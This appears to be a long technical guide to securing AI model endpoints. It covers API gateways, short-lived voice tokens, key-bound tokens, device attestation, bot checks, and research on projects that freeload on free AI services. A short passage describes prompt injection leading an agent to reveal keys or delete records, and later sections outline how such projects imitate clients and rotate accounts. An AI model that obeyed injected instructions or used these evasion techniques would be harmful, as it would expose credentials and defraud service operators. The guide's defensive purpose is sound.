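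3. It obtains a credential for the provider.
4. It checks the limits on request rate and spending, and forwards the request if they allow it.

The credential used in the third step depends on the provider and the caller. For application traffic, the gateway can use a short-lived credential scoped to the calling application. The gateway never passes the provider's credential back to the application, so a leaked configuration file exposes only the internal credential.

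The gateway refuses any request that fails the access check. It returns the same "not found" error for a forbidden model as for one that doesn't exist, so callers can't use error messages to discover restricted models. If the service that makes access decisions is unavailable, the gateway rejects all requests that depend on it, so an outage can block legitimate work but can't turn off the restrictions.

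Sasidharan and colleagues work at PayPal and describe their own system. In their benchmark, the gateway added a median delay of 4 milliseconds at more than 2,200 requests per second. This shows that central checks don't have to make an AI feature noticeably slower, but it doesn't measure how well the gateway resists misuse. The paper's detailed rules on models and budgets apply to people, including those acting through another platform, while applications are subject to the terms of their registration instead.

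The retailer could use the same arrangement on a smaller scale by registering the assistant, the report job and the staff tool separately, each with its own internal credential, list of models and usage record. The arrangement would fail if the report's programmer copied the assistant's credential into the job, because the gateway checks the credential, not which program sent it. The gateway is also a more valuable target than any one application, since an intruder there could obtain credentials for all of them.

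### Credentials that an agent can use but not read

The same separation matters inside an AI agent. A key is at risk once it enters the text that the model reads, as with the leaky agent skills that Chen and colleagues found. The agent software may then copy the key into conversation histories, logs and generated code. An attacker can also make the agent reveal the key through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads.

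*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) argues for keeping such keys in a vault outside the agent. The agent sees only the name of a connector, such as "GitHub". When the agent's code sends a request to GitHub, a trusted component outside that code adds the credential. It adds the credential only to requests for the address registered with the connector, so the agent can't send it to an attacker's server.

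The researchers tested this design in September 2026 with 16 probes, and all 16 gave the expected security result. A request to GitHub succeeded even though the agent's code contained no credential and found none in its settings or in the files the researchers checked. Three outside services that repeat back whatever they receive also showed no sign of one. The successful GitHub request is an important control because a broken network connection could have produced the same clean results.

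The researchers work for Corvic AI and were testing its product, Corvic Security Vault. They chose the probes themselves and didn't test some obvious routes of attack, such as a permitted site that redirects the request elsewhere. In a separate check, a connector to an economic data service failed to log in because the vault put the key in the wrong part of the request. The error didn't expose the key, but it shows that storing keys centrally doesn't guarantee that they are configured correctly.

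Kenney and colleagues also scored eight threats by likelihood and impact, with a maximum of 25. They estimated that the vault reduces the risk score for a secret pasted into a prompt from 25 to 4, but the score for a connector with excessive permissions only from 20 to 15. They did not measure these reductions, but the reason for the difference is sound. If a connector's credential can delete records, an attacker can trick the agent into deleting them without ever seeing the credential.

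Suppose the retailer later lets its assistant look up orders. The connector's credential should let it read the signed-in shopper's orders, but not change them or read anyone else's. The order system should enforce these limits itself, because instructions to the model don't reliably enforce them.

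## Issuing short-lived tokens

The retailer's app can't safely hold the provider key, but it has to hold some credential, and the phone's owner can copy that credential. A short-lived token limits how long the copy is useful. For the text assistant, the retailer's login service issues the token and the proxy checks it. For a live voice assistant, the provider can issue a token that lets the app connect to the model directly.

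If the retailer lets shoppers speak to the assistant, sending the audio through the proxy would slow each reply and require a continuous stream for every caller. Developers using OpenAI's live voice interface once had no other secure choice, as Willison explained in *OpenAI WebRTC Audio demo* (2024). In December 2024, OpenAI introduced a token that gave a browser 60 seconds to open a connection, which could then last up to 30 minutes. Google, xAI and Mistral now offer similar tokens. All four companies limit these tokens to live connections, so the text assistant still needs its proxy.

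### From sign-in to expiry

The procedure is much the same at every provider. *One-time tokens*, a guide from the voice model vendor Inworld, gives the most detail on the checks the app's server should make.

1. The shopper signs in to the retailer's server and taps the microphone.
2. The app asks the server for a voice token. The server checks the login, whether the account may use voice, and whether it has reached its limit.
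3. The server sends the provider a request, authenticated with the provider key. The request says how long the token should last and, where the provider allows it, which model and settings it covers.
4. The provider returns the token and its expiry time. The server passes only these to the app and marks the reply so that the browser won't store it.
5. The app connects to the provider with the token, and the shopper starts talking. The audio doesn't pass through the retailer's server.
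6. The token expires. To open another connection, the app has to return to step 2.

Step 2 decides who can use the model. Google's *Ephemeral tokens* warns that the tokens are only as secure as the server's user authentication. The sample code in xAI's *Ephemeral Tokens* and the Realtime part of OpenAI's *Connect a browser to GPT-Live* returns a token to anyone who requests one, while Inworld's example refuses callers who haven't signed in or lack permission. A developer who copies the xAI or OpenAI example without adding a login lets anyone use the model, just as an open proxy would.

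OpenAI also offers a method that puts no provider credential in the app. The browser sends its connection details to the retailer's server, which adds the session's settings and forwards everything to OpenAI, authenticating with the provider key. The server returns OpenAI's answer to the browser, and audio then flows directly between the browser and OpenAI. OpenAI recommends this method for its Realtime interface because it is simpler and connects faster. However, no session can start if the retailer's server is down.

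The server's address for starting sessions still needs protection. In GPT-Live, OpenAI's newer voice interface, creating a session this way is billed as 15 seconds of voice time. OpenAI credits that amount toward the session's charges once the session is running, but an outsider could run up a bill by creating sessions and never speaking. OpenAI therefore tells developers to add a login, permission checks and request limits before they open the address to users.

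### How the providers' rules differ

The table gives the rules for six kinds of token. The entries for OpenAI come mainly from *Create client secret*, those for Google from *Live API* and those for Mistral from *Client authentication*, all published by the companies themselves. Some rules differ at Inworld and at Decart, which runs models for live video.

| Provider | Time allowed for connecting | Connections per token | Control over model and settings | Running session after expiry |
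|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 10 seconds to 2 hours; default 10 minutes | Unlimited | Server can attach settings, but the client can override them | May continue |
| Google | Under 20 hours; default 1 minute | 1 by default; server can remove the limit | Server can lock some or all settings | Google rejects messages after a second expiry time, by default 30 minutes after issue |
| xAI | Server chooses; 5 minutes in the example | Not stated | Server can't attach settings | Not stated |
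| Mistral | About 60 seconds; adjustable | Unlimited | Token works with one model | Not stated |
| Decart | 1 second to 1 hour; default 60 seconds | Unlimited | Server can list permitted models | Continues, up to a separate limit if the server sets one |
| Inworld, one-time token | Up to 1 hour; default 15 minutes | 1 | Token has all the permissions of the key that created it | May continue |

The lifetime of a token often limits only when a session can start. An OpenAI session can last up to 60 minutes, according to OpenAI's *Developer notes on the Realtime API*. A thief who connects just before a 10-minute token expires could use the endpoint until about 70 minutes after the token was issued, and could open several sessions before the token expires. The token described in AssemblyAI's *Generate temporary Voice Agent token* opens only one session and must be used within 10 minutes at most,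 but that session can last three hours unless the developer sets a lower limit.

The retailer therefore needs to limit the session as well as the token. Decart gives the example of a token that can start sessions for five minutes after issue. Each session lasts at most two minutes, so all use ends within seven minutes. Google's second expiry time has a similar effect. Inworld's *Session tokens* describes a different token, which Inworld requires for live voice conversations. This token lasts a few hours and works any number of times, but when Inworld enforces its expiry, it also closes the running conversation.

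Once the app has connected with a single-use token, a copy found later in a log is worthless. Inworld uses up the token as soon as the token authenticates, even if the request then fails because of a wrong setting. But if a thief uses the token first, the thief gets the connection and the shopper gets an error. Inworld therefore tells developers not to put tokens in web addresses, which servers routinely log. A single connection can carry any number of messages, so single use doesn't limit how much the token's holder can spend.

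The providers' defaults can be too permissive for the retailer. OpenAI's tokens currently last 10 minutes by default, while those from an older OpenAI interface all expire after one minute. Decart's tokens work with every model unless the server lists the permitted ones. Inworld's tokens have all the permissions of the key used to create them, so the retailer should create them from a key that can only run the voice service. xAI's *Voice* shows the app naming the model when it connects, so the server can't choose the model through the token.

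None of these companies documents a way to cancel a single token early, and Decart and Inworld say they don't offer one. Inworld customers can delete the parent key, which cancels all its tokens, or use a one-time token themselves before anyone else does. The retailer can refuse to issue more tokens to a suspended account, but any token it already holds will usually work until it expires. The retailer has more control over the text assistant, because the assistant's proxy can check the account's status before each question and stop a thief between questions.

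### Settings that the app can change

OpenAI and Google both let the server set the model, instructions and tools when it requests a token, but they differ in what they let the app do afterwards.

OpenAI applies the attached settings as defaults to any session the token opens, but according to its reference, "these can also be overridden by the client connection". After connecting, the app can send an update message that changes any setting except the voice and the model, according to *Class SessionUpdateEvent*, part of the documentation for OpenAI's Java library. The update can also remove the instructions. If the retailer had told the model to discuss only deliveries and returns, someone with a copied token could delete that rule and use the model for other tasks.

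OpenAI's documentation doesn't make clear whether the app can also choose a different model when it first connects. The retailer should assume that it can, and restrict the whole OpenAI project to the intended voice model. The retailer could also create sessions from its own server, which keeps the original instructions off the phone but doesn't by itself prevent later updates to them. In *WebRTC*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer complains that users could replace the instructions and use the model for other purposes, and concludes that only a proxy can hide the instructions from the app.

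Google lets the server enforce the settings. The result depends on whether the server attaches a configuration to the token and whether it also lists particular fields to lock, as Google explains:

- If the server attaches no configuration, the app's own configuration applies.
- If it attaches a configuration without a list, Google uses that configuration and ignores the app's.
- If it attaches a configuration with a list, Google enforces the listed fields and takes the others from the app.

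A Google token without a configuration is therefore no more restricted than OpenAI's. If the list contains only the model, the app can still supply its own instructions, so the retailer should attach a complete configuration and leave the list empty. Google doesn't allow configuration changes while a connection is open, so an update message can't override the locked settings.

Locking the instructions keeps them in every conversation, but the model may still not follow them, as OpenAI warns in its description of the instructions setting.

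### What a stolen token can cost

For the text assistant, the retailer can calculate the most that one stolen token can cost:

```
maximum calls = calls allowed per minute × minutes until expiry
maximum loss  = maximum calls × cost per call
```

Suppose the proxy allows each account 6 requests a minute. A token stolen immediately after issue then has these limits, at half a cent per call:

| Lifetime | Maximum calls | Maximum loss |
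|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 90 | $0.45 |
| 1 hour | 360 | $1.80 |
| 7 days | 60,480 | $302.40 |

A thief who steals a token later in its life has less time to use it. If theft is equally likely at any moment before the token expires, the average maximum loss is half the figure in the table.

The lifetime also affects whether theft is profitable. At Vercel's estimated resale price of 5 to 10% of the list price, the 90 calls from a 15-minute token would earn a reseller less than five cents, while the 60,480 calls from a week-long token would earn $15 to $30 from a single theft. Stealing a new token every 15 minutes is hardly worth the effort unless the reseller can automate it.

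The calculation depends on two other controls. The proxy has to enforce the rate limit, because otherwise a program could send thousands of requests in 15 minutes. It also has to limit the length of each request and answer. If a coding tool's prompts cost ten times as much as a shopper's questions, the 15-minute loss would rise to $4.50.

A voice token needs a different calculation, because the provider charges for a continuous conversation and the connection bypasses the retailer's proxy. The maximum loss per connection is the longest permitted session multiplied by the price per minute. If the token is reusable, that figure is multiplied by the number of sessions a thief can open before the token expires. If that number is unlimited, the token's lifetime alone doesn't cap the loss, and the retailer has to rely on the provider's rate and spending limits.

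### When anyone can get another token

These limits apply to each token separately, so they do little to stop a thief if the retailer's server issues tokens to anyone. When a token expires after 15 minutes, the thief requests another and continues at the same rate, much as Ibrahim and colleagues did with an Android app's guest tokens. At 6 calls a minute, this costs the retailer $43.20 a day, whether the tokens last 15 minutes or an hour.

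The thief can also hold several tokens at once. With 100 guest accounts, each allowed 6 calls a minute, a script could make 600 calls a minute. Those calls would cost $3 a minute, or $4,320 a day.

The retailer should therefore require a login before issuing a token, limit how many tokens each account can request, and count use by account, because a shopper could reset a per-token allowance by requesting a new token. Decart and Inworld also don't let a token create other tokens, so a thief can't use a stolen token to create a replacement.

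A provider's limit on issuing tokens isn't a substitute. Inworld allows each key to create 60 tokens a minute, and all the retailer's shoppers would share that allowance. An outsider who kept requesting tokens could use it up and prevent shoppers from connecting. Ordinary use could also exceed the limit. The retailer's 60,000 daily questions average about 42 a minute, so busy periods could pass 60 if each question needed its own one-time token.

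Some providers help the retailer trace tokens to accounts. OpenAI lets the server attach a scrambled user identifier to a token, and Inworld accepts a reference chosen by the server and attaches it to requests made with the token. If one shopper's token is used for hours of speech, the retailer can see which account to suspend.

### What happened to the iPhone apps after 90 days

Gao and colleagues provide evidence of how well developers implement expiry. They warned the developers of the 282 iPhone apps whose model access they had been able to reuse, then resent the original requests 90 days later.

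| Result of the second test | Exposed key or open proxy | Bearer token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server refused the request | 27 | 51 | 78 |
| Server still returned an answer | 36 | 30 | 66 |
| Researchers couldn't reach the server | 47 | 36 | 83 |
| Server reported too many requests | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Server returned another error | 27 | 19 | 46 |
| All | 146 | 136 | 282 |

According to the paper's abstract, 72% of the apps "remained exploitable", but this doesn't match the table. The 72% includes every app that didn't refuse the request, even the 83 whose servers the researchers couldn't reach. The 66 that still answered are 23% of the total. Some of the 55 servers that returned other errors or reported too many requests may also have remained open. If all 55 had, the figure would be 43%.

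The abstract also overstates how many apps were repaired. It says that 28% had fixed the problem, counting all 78 that refused the request. But 51 of those had used bearer tokens, which should have expired during the 90 days even if the developer did nothing, so their refusals show that expiry worked but not that anyone responded to the warning. Only 27 apps, just under 10% of the 282, showed a definite change: 15 had revoked an exposed key and 12 had added a login to an open proxy. Some developers may also have shut down their servers because of the warning, but the test can't distinguish them from developers who had abandoned their apps.

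Most of the 36 apps with an exposed key or open proxy that still answered were open proxies, which had no token to expire. The other 30 did use tokens, and the researchers examined each token to find out why it still worked:

- 13 apps used a fixed token with no expiry date.
- 6 used JWTs that lasted at least 100 days.
- 5 used JWTs with no `exp` field.
- 5 used JWTs that had expired, but their servers accepted them anyway.
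- 1 used a token that the paper classes as short-lived, without explaining why it still worked.

One of the long-lived tokens came from an app with more than 100,000 user ratings. Its developer had signed it properly but set it to expire in 2125, a hundred years after issue. At the retailer's rate limit and prices, a token like this would allow about 316 million calls, worth almost $1.6 million. The developer could stop the token from working sooner by blocking the account or by changing the signing key, which would sign everyone out.

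Another app signed users in anonymously and gave them tokens that lasted one hour, but its server didn't enforce the expiry. The researchers sent one of these tokens 128 days after it had expired, and the server still returned an answer. The paper doesn't identify the programming error. A common cause is using a library function that decodes a JWT without verifying it. Enforcing the expiry would have made the copied token useless, but an outsider could still have signed in anonymously and obtained a new one.

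The retailer's proxy should check each token's signature, issuer and audience, and refuse any token that has expired or has no `exp` field. It should also refuse a token that expires later than the retailer's policy allows. With a 15-minute policy, the proxy would reject a token that expires in 2125, even if a misconfigured login service had issued it.

Gao and colleagues sent the old tokens again but didn't try to get new ones. Their results are better evidence about stolen copies of a token than about continuing access, because some of the 51 apps that refused the old tokens may give a fresh one to anyone who asks.

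### The costs of short lifetimes

Limiting tokens to a few seconds for safety makes the retailer's app slower and less reliable. Before each voice session, the app has to contact the retailer's server, which has to contact the provider before the app can connect. If the app requests the token when the page loads, the token may expire before the shopper needs it. Decart warns that its 60-second tokens have usually expired by the time a user has allowed camera access and pressed start. Decart and Mistral both recommend requesting the token just before connecting.

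A slow upload can cause the same problem. Decart checks the token after the whole upload has arrived, so a token for a large file has to last longer than the upload takes. The retailer could give these tokens a longer lifetime and keep the shorter one for ordinary voice sessions.

Decart signs its tokens so that the server receiving a connection can verify them without looking them up in a central database. This makes connecting faster but revocation harder, because the server has no record of which tokens have been cancelled. The retailer's proxy already looks up each shopper's account and allowance, so checking there for a suspended account adds little delay.

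Clock errors matter more as token lifetimes get shorter. Decart's software for apps checks a token's expiry time before connecting and allows for a clock difference of 5 seconds. If it relies on the phone's clock, it will reject every 60-second token as expired on a phone whose clock is two minutes ahead. Servers can allow for larger differences, but this also extends the life of stolen tokens. A two-minute allowance extends the life of a 15-minute token by 13% but triples that of a one-minute token.

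For the text assistant, the retailer also has to avoid making shoppers sign in every 15 minutes. The usual solution is a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that the app exchanges for new access tokens. The app sends the access token with every question but sends the refresh token only to the login service, so the refresh token is less likely to appear in the proxy's logs. Inworld's speech software has a related feature that requests a new token from the developer's server shortly before the old one expires.

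The refresh token is usually also a bearer token, so a thief who copies it can keep getting access tokens. If it lasts 30 days, the thief can make up to 259,200 calls at the retailer's rate limit, which would cost $1,296. The 45-cent limit then applies only if the thief steals just an access token. A thief who can read the app's storage will probably find both, though a token bound to a cryptographic key on the phone won't work without that key.

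The retailer can reduce this risk by making each refresh token work only once. When the app uses a refresh token, the login service returns a new one with the new access token. If the old refresh token is used again, either a thief has copied it or the app has lost the latest reply. The login service can't distinguish these cases, so it cancels the whole sign-in and the shopper has to log in again. A poor mobile connection can therefore sign out an honest shopper. The login service can make this less common by accepting the old refresh token for a few more seconds, but a thief can use it in that time too.

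## Checking that a request comes from the real application

A login lets the retailer identify the account behind a question, but not the program that sent it. If a shopper's script presents a token copied from the website, the token passes all the proxy's checks. A shorter token lifetime doesn't solve this, because the script can sign in again.

To refuse the script, the proxy needs evidence that the real app can produce but the script can't. No such evidence is conclusive, because the user controls the device the app runs on. But some kinds cost much more to fake than others, and a reseller earning a twentieth of a cent per call can't afford to spend much on faking them.

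### Names and headers

The weakest evidence is the information an app sends about itself, such as its name, version number or identifier, because a script can send the same text. Hou and colleagues found code that adjusts headers or client identity to suit the product in 287 of the 1,588 routes they traced.

A secret that ships with the app can't prove that a request comes from the app, because other programs can copy it. In *Account Restricted Without WARNING*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one developer points out that Google publishes the identifier and secret of its Gemini command-line tool in the tool's source code. OpenClaw, an independent AI agent, extracts them from the installed program.

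The Origin header is slightly more useful. A browser adds it to name the site whose page sent the request, and code on the page can't change it. The retailer can check it to stop another website from building the assistant into its own pages and calling the proxy from its visitors' browsers. But a program outside a browser can set the header to any value. Such a program is also unaffected by cross-origin rules, which only control which sites can read a reply in a browser.

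### Behavioural bot checks

A behavioural check looks for signs that software, not a person, is operating the browser. Sabic (2026), in *How to protect your AI endpoints with Vercel BotID*, describes how Vercel's service does this:

1. The developer lists the assistant's address as one to protect.
2. When a shopper opens the page, BotID's script runs in the browser and collects signals.
3. The script attaches headers with the outcome to each request for a listed address.
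4. Before calling the model, the server runs a function that classifies the request, and it returns code 403 if the function reports a bot.

A simple script never runs BotID's code, so its requests lack the headers and the server refuses them. BotID's free level catches such scripts. The paid level, Deep Analysis, uses a machine-learning model from the security company Kasada to look for harder cases, such as software that controls a real browser and sends its traffic through home internet connections.

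This check is probabilistic, and it can be late. Sabic reports an incident in which traffic rose by 500% and Deep Analysis took about ten minutes to identify and block the new bots. It detected identical browser fingerprints, the combinations of settings that distinguish one browser from another, at many network addresses. The same rise would give the retailer about 208 extra requests a minute, so a ten-minute delay would cost about $10.

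The check can also block legitimate visitors. Some shoppers use AI agents to browse for them, and BotID classifies those agents as bots unless the developer exempts them by name. BotID also depends on a browser running its script, so the retailer's phone app needs a different check.

### Tokens bound to a private key

Unlike a bearer token, a key-bound token works only for a caller that can prove it holds a particular private key. Two internet standards describe how to bind tokens to keys.

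RFC 9449 defines DPoP, short for Demonstrating Proof of Possession. The app first creates a pair of keys, one public and one private, and keeps the private one. When the shopper signs in, the login service writes a fingerprint of the public key into the access token. For every later request, the app signs a small JWT called a proof and sends it along with the token. Decoded, the claims in a proof might look like this:

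```
{
  "htm": "POST",
  "htu": "https://api.retailer.example/ask",
  "iat": 1796471400,
  "jti": "k7Qx-20931",
  "ath": "(a hash of the access token)"
}
```

The first two lines give the method and address of the request, `iat` is the time of signing, and `jti` is an identifier that the app never reuses. The proof's header contains the public key. The proxy checks the signature with that key, compares the key with the fingerprint in the token, and confirms that the other claims match the request and that the proof is recent.

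A thief who finds the access token in a log can't use it, because they can't sign a proof. Someone who captures a whole request could still replay it while the proof counts as recent, unless the proxy records each `jti` it accepts and refuses repeats. The proof doesn't cover the text of the question, so DPoP relies on the encrypted connection to stop anyone from changing that text.

RFC 8705 uses mutual TLS, in which both ends of an encrypted connection present certificates. When it opens the connection, the caller proves that it holds its certificate's private key, so it doesn't need a separate proof for each request. This suits servers that call each other but is awkward in a browser, where the user may have to install and select a certificate. It also takes extra configuration when a content delivery network ends the encrypted connection before the request reaches the proxy.

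Both standards stop a thief from using a shopper's stolen token, but they don't stop the shopper from calling the retailer's endpoint with a script. The script can create its own keys, sign in with a real account and receive a token bound to its key, so every proof it sends will be valid. Key binding would still interfere with projects that copy a signed-in session out of a browser, because a copied token is useless without its key, provided the browser keeps the key in a form that the user can't export. Such copying is common. Hou and colleagues found code that imports or stores credentials in 298 routes, compared with 112 that handle login themselves.

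### Device attestation

Attestation is signed evidence from a device or platform that a request comes from a genuine, unmodified app. Apple and Google produce this evidence with keys that neither the app nor the phone's owner holds, so copying the app's code is not enough to forge it.

Firebase, Google's toolkit for app developers, offers attestation through a service called App Check. If the retailer used it with its own proxy, a question would go through these steps:

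1. The app asks an attestation provider for evidence. This is App Attest or DeviceCheck on Apple devices, Play Integrity on Android, and reCAPTCHA Enterprise on the website.
2. The app sends the evidence to App Check, which verifies it and returns a signed App Check token.
3. The app sends the question to the proxy with both the shopper's login token and the App Check token.
4. The proxy verifies both tokens and refuses the request if either is missing or invalid.
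5. The proxy attaches the provider key and calls the model.

Both tokens are necessary because the login identifies the account, while the App Check token is evidence about the software sending the request. Firebase's *Securing a retail AI endpoint from abuse for virtual try on* uses both to protect a clothes shop's image generator and limits each signed-in user to five images an hour.

By default, the app repeats the first two steps only when its App Check token expires. Until then, the token is a bearer token, so someone could take one from a real phone and attach it to a script's requests.

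Single-use tokens close this gap, but they are optional. According to Firebase, the guided setup for AI Logic, its service for calling Gemini from an app, has enforced basic App Check automatically since early July 2026. Replay protection is a separate setting that developers can disable, use only for monitoring, or enforce. Firebase recommends it, but in its instructions for turning on basic protection, it tells developers to choose "Disabled" for replay protection. A team that follows only those instructions gets attestation, but its tokens can be reused.

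The option is also fairly new in AI Logic. Firebase (2026) announced strictly single-use tokens for May 2026. Until then, developers could shorten a token's life to five minutes, but someone could still use it many times before it expired.

Single-use tokens add at least two network exchanges to every question before the model starts. The app has to get a new token, and the proxy has to contact App Check to mark it as used. Firebase warns that this adds some delay and, with some attestation providers, a charge. The retailer could hide the delay from the first exchange by fetching a token while the shopper types. The proxy has to wait for the second exchange before calling the model, since otherwise the retailer might pay to answer a request that used a copied token.

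Enforcement also locks out old versions of the app, which don't send single-use tokens. Firebase therefore suggests monitoring how many requests arrive with reused tokens before enforcing. Debug tokens also need to be kept secret, because they let a test version of the app pass App Check without attestation, and a leaked one would let a script do the same.

Attestation doesn't show that a person typed the question, because software can operate a genuine app on a genuine phone. If tokens are single-use, the phone has to produce a new one for every unauthorized call, which slows down whoever runs the software but doesn't stop them.

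The check is also weaker on the website. Browsers have no equivalent of App Attest to prove that the retailer's page is running unmodified, so reCAPTCHA Enterprise can only estimate whether the visitor is genuine. If the proxy treats web and phone requests alike, anyone who can't imitate the phone app will imitate the website. The retailer should record which kind of evidence came with each request and set lower rate limits for requests with the weaker kind.

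### Why the check should run on every request

Many sites check for bots once, at sign-up or login. Vercel argues that this is nearly useless for an AI endpoint, because the attacker pays to get past the check once and then spreads that cost over thousands of calls:

```
bypass cost per call = cost of passing the check once ÷ calls made per pass
```

Suppose passing a check costs an attacker one cent, an illustrative figure because Vercel doesn't publish one. The retailer's answers cost half a cent each, so a reseller who charges 5 to 10% of the list price earns 0.025 to 0.05 cents per call.

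| When the check runs | Calls per pass | Bypass cost per call |
|---|---|---|
| Once per session | 1,000 | 0.001 cents |
| Every five minutes, at 6 calls a minute | 30 | 0.033 cents |
| On every request | 1 | 1 cent |

Bypassing the check adds only a thousandth of a cent to the cost of each call if the check runs once per session, which a reseller would barely notice. If it runs on every request, the bypass costs twice as much as the stolen inference, so even someone who wants the calls for private use would do better to pay the provider.

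The five-minute row resembles the method the AI company Nous Research uses in its chat app. According to Vercel, the app repeats the bot check periodically, and the server stores a successful result for a short time and runs the model only while it has one. In the example, bypassing the check would cost a reseller between two-thirds and four-thirds of the income from each call, depending on the resale price. A shorter interval or a stricter rate limit would make resale unprofitable.

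Vercel goes further and claims that defeating a check on every call isn't worth the cost even when inference is expensive, but the arithmetic doesn't support this. A $2 agent prompt resells for 10 to 20 cents at the same discount, so a one-cent bypass would leave most of the income. Checking each request works for the retailer because its answers are cheap, and would stop working if the proxy accepted long coding prompts. The argument also depends on the attacker paying again for each pass. If someone writes a program that passes the check automatically, the cost per call falls towards zero until the defender changes the check. *Vercel BotID*, an independent guide to the service, argues that attackers have to redo this work every week, but gives no measurements.

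The defender also pays for each check. According to the same guide, Deep Analysis costs $1 per 1,000 checks, or a tenth of a cent each. The retailer would pay $60 a day to check its 60,000 daily questions, a fifth of what it spends on the model. Vercel calls verification one of the cheapest protections per call, which is fair when a prompt costs $2 but less so when an answer costs half a cent. The retailer could normally use the free level and turn on Deep Analysis when traffic looks suspicious, but it would then catch new attacks later.

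### How freeloading projects get in

The best evidence on how outsiders imitate real applications comes from Hou and colleagues, who searched in 2026 for public projects that repackage free access to AI products, a practice they call service freeloading. They left out projects that rely solely on paid subscriptions, developer keys or models on the user's own machine.

The team began with 100 code repositories found by hand through GitHub, Google, Reddit and the Chinese technology forum LINUX DO. Two researchers worked out rules on 30 of them, then each labelled the other 70 independently. They agreed almost perfectly (Cohen's kappa was 0.919, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Of the 100 repositories, 76 qualified. The team used patterns in those 76 to search GitHub more widely with 24 queries, then narrowed the results.

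| Requirement | Repositories left |
|---|---|
| Appears in the search results, after removing duplicates | 5,181 |
| Contains more than a list of links or a tutorial | 5,032 |
| Offers an interface in OpenAI's, Anthropic's or Gemini's format | 1,216 |
| Sends the caller's prompt to a model and returns the answer | 767 |
| Gets the answer through free access to a website or official client | 510 |

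An AI coding agent traced the prompts through the code of the 1,216 repositories. People reviewed all 510 that remained and confirmed 507. They also reviewed a random sample of 100 rejected repositories and found two that should have been included. If that rate held for all 4,522 rejected candidates, the search would have missed about 90 projects, though two cases are too few for a firm estimate. After correcting these errors and merging the results with the first 76, the team had 513 projects, with 1,588 routes to 64 services.

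GitHub users created 93.0% of the projects in 2026, including 91 in September and 84 in October. The median project has one star, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark, while the top ten have 89.0% of all the stars. Of 199 projects that the team could follow for three months after the month they were created, 110 had no further changes. A defender therefore faces a few popular, maintained tools and many copies and abandoned experiments.

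Just over half the projects support at least one of the general chat sites DeepSeek, Gemini, Qwen and ChatGPT. A shop's chatbot is a less typical target, though the 64 services include Chipotle's.

Two projects take very different routes. One uses the anonymous access that ChatGPT offers to visitors who haven't signed in, so it needs no account. The other manages a pool of accounts for Antigravity, Google's coding tool. It picks an account with free allowance left, then passes the prompt to a component of Google's software running on the operator's computer.

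Across the whole set, 304 routes select or rotate accounts in this way. Another 195 contain code for handling access challenges, so some services already run checks that this code is written to answer. The study does not report how often any of this code succeeds.

The researchers labelled each route with the techniques it uses. Two of them agreed on 92% of labels in a sample of 50 projects, and an AI agent proposed labels for the rest. The paper doesn't clearly explain how people checked those proposals. Reviewers removed 23 of the 1,398 proposed labels it lists, but the final table contains about 8,000 labels, and the sample is too small to account for the difference. The three main categories are easier to tell apart than the finer ones, so their totals are probably more reliable.

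### Which checks each route would meet

Hou and colleagues advised the affected services to check eligibility at the inference endpoint, limit credential reuse and watch for accounts acting together. They didn't test any of these defences, so the last two columns of this table are inferences from how each technique works.

| Technique | Routes | Likely obstacle | Likely to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
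| The project's own code imitates the product's requests | 1,322 (83.2%) | Device attestation; bot checks that need a real browser | App names, headers and logins |
| The project works through a browser | 228 (14.4%) | Behavioural checks, when they notice automation | Origin checks and key-bound tokens |
| The project drives the official client | 38 (2.4%) | Limits on each account's use | Key-bound tokens and attestation of the client |
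| The project selects or rotates accounts, in combination with any technique above | 304 (19.1%) | Limits on new accounts; counting use across related accounts | Any check that looks only at the program |

The 83.2% figure counts routes in source code, so it does not measure how much freeloading attestation would stop. One popular route may carry more traffic than a thousand obscure ones. The projects' developers also imitate requests directly only because that is the easiest method that works today. If it stopped working, some would switch to automated browsers or the official client.

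Such a switch would still leave them with less capacity, because each automated browser takes up memory and handles few conversations, while a program that imitates requests can send many at once. In the study, code that limits simultaneous or rapid requests appears in 28% of the browser routes but only 4% of the direct ones, which suggests that browsers are the scarcer resource.

### Subscription logins restricted to official clients

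Of the 62 services in the study whose terms the researchers could obtain, 58 prohibit at least one of the practices involved, such as automated access or account sharing. Anthropic and Google have also blocked unofficial programs, including ones that paying customers ran on their own accounts.

The dispute is about price. A subscriber pays a fixed monthly fee to use a coding tool, while a developer with a provider's API key pays for every model token. Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Antigravity accept subscription logins. Independent tools such as OpenCode and OpenClaw used the same logins, so their users paid the subscription price.

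In January 2026 Anthropic began refusing tools that posed as Claude Code. VentureBeat reported that OpenCode had been sending headers that made its requests look like Claude Code's. Anthropic's new filters also banned some accounts by mistake, and the company reversed those bans. Anthropic employee Thariq Shihipar said the company blocked unofficial tools because they produce unusual traffic without the diagnostic data that Claude Code returns, which makes it harder for Anthropic to fix faults, set rate limits and help customers (PiunikaWeb, 2026).

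Many developers thought cost was the real reason. One estimated that a month of Claude Code on the $200 plan could easily use tokens worth more than $1,000 at developer prices. The two explanations are compatible, and Anthropic's later decisions show that cost was important. In May it announced that subscribers could use outside agent tools again, but with a separate monthly credit. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) linked this to a shortage of computing capacity, since an agent can make thousands of requests where a person makes dozens.

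Anthropic paused that plan on 15 June after protests, and its current position is unclear. Its *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) tells customers that third-party apps still draw on their subscription limits. But its legal terms reserve subscription logins for ordinary use of Anthropic's own applications, and forbid other developers to offer a Claude login in their products or route users' requests through subscription credentials. A subscriber may still sign in to an unmodified copy of Claude Code that another company hosts. *Anthropic's Confusing Claude Subscription Policy, Explained*, from Engineer's Codex, recounts similar confusion earlier, when Anthropic added a ban on using these logins in other tools to its documentation and then said that nothing was changing.

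In February 2026, Google cut off Antigravity customers who had connected the service to OpenClaw. Varun Mohan, an engineer at Google DeepMind, said this use had badly degraded the service for others and that capacity was limited, according to VentureBeat. He also acknowledged that some of the customers hadn't known about the rule against it. Several said they had lost their whole Google accounts, but Google said it had blocked only Antigravity. On 27 February, Google restored everyone's access but kept the ban on such use. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that Google now lists Claude Code, OpenClaw and OpenCode as tools that customers may not use with an Antigravity login, and tells customers who want such tools to use an API key.

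Google has the same rule for Gemini CLI, its command-line tool. Google's *License, Terms of Service, and Privacy Notices* allows anyone to reuse the tool's code but prohibits other software from using the tool's login to reach the service behind it. The rule now affects fewer people because Google has been moving free users to Antigravity's command-line tool (FOSS Force, 2026).

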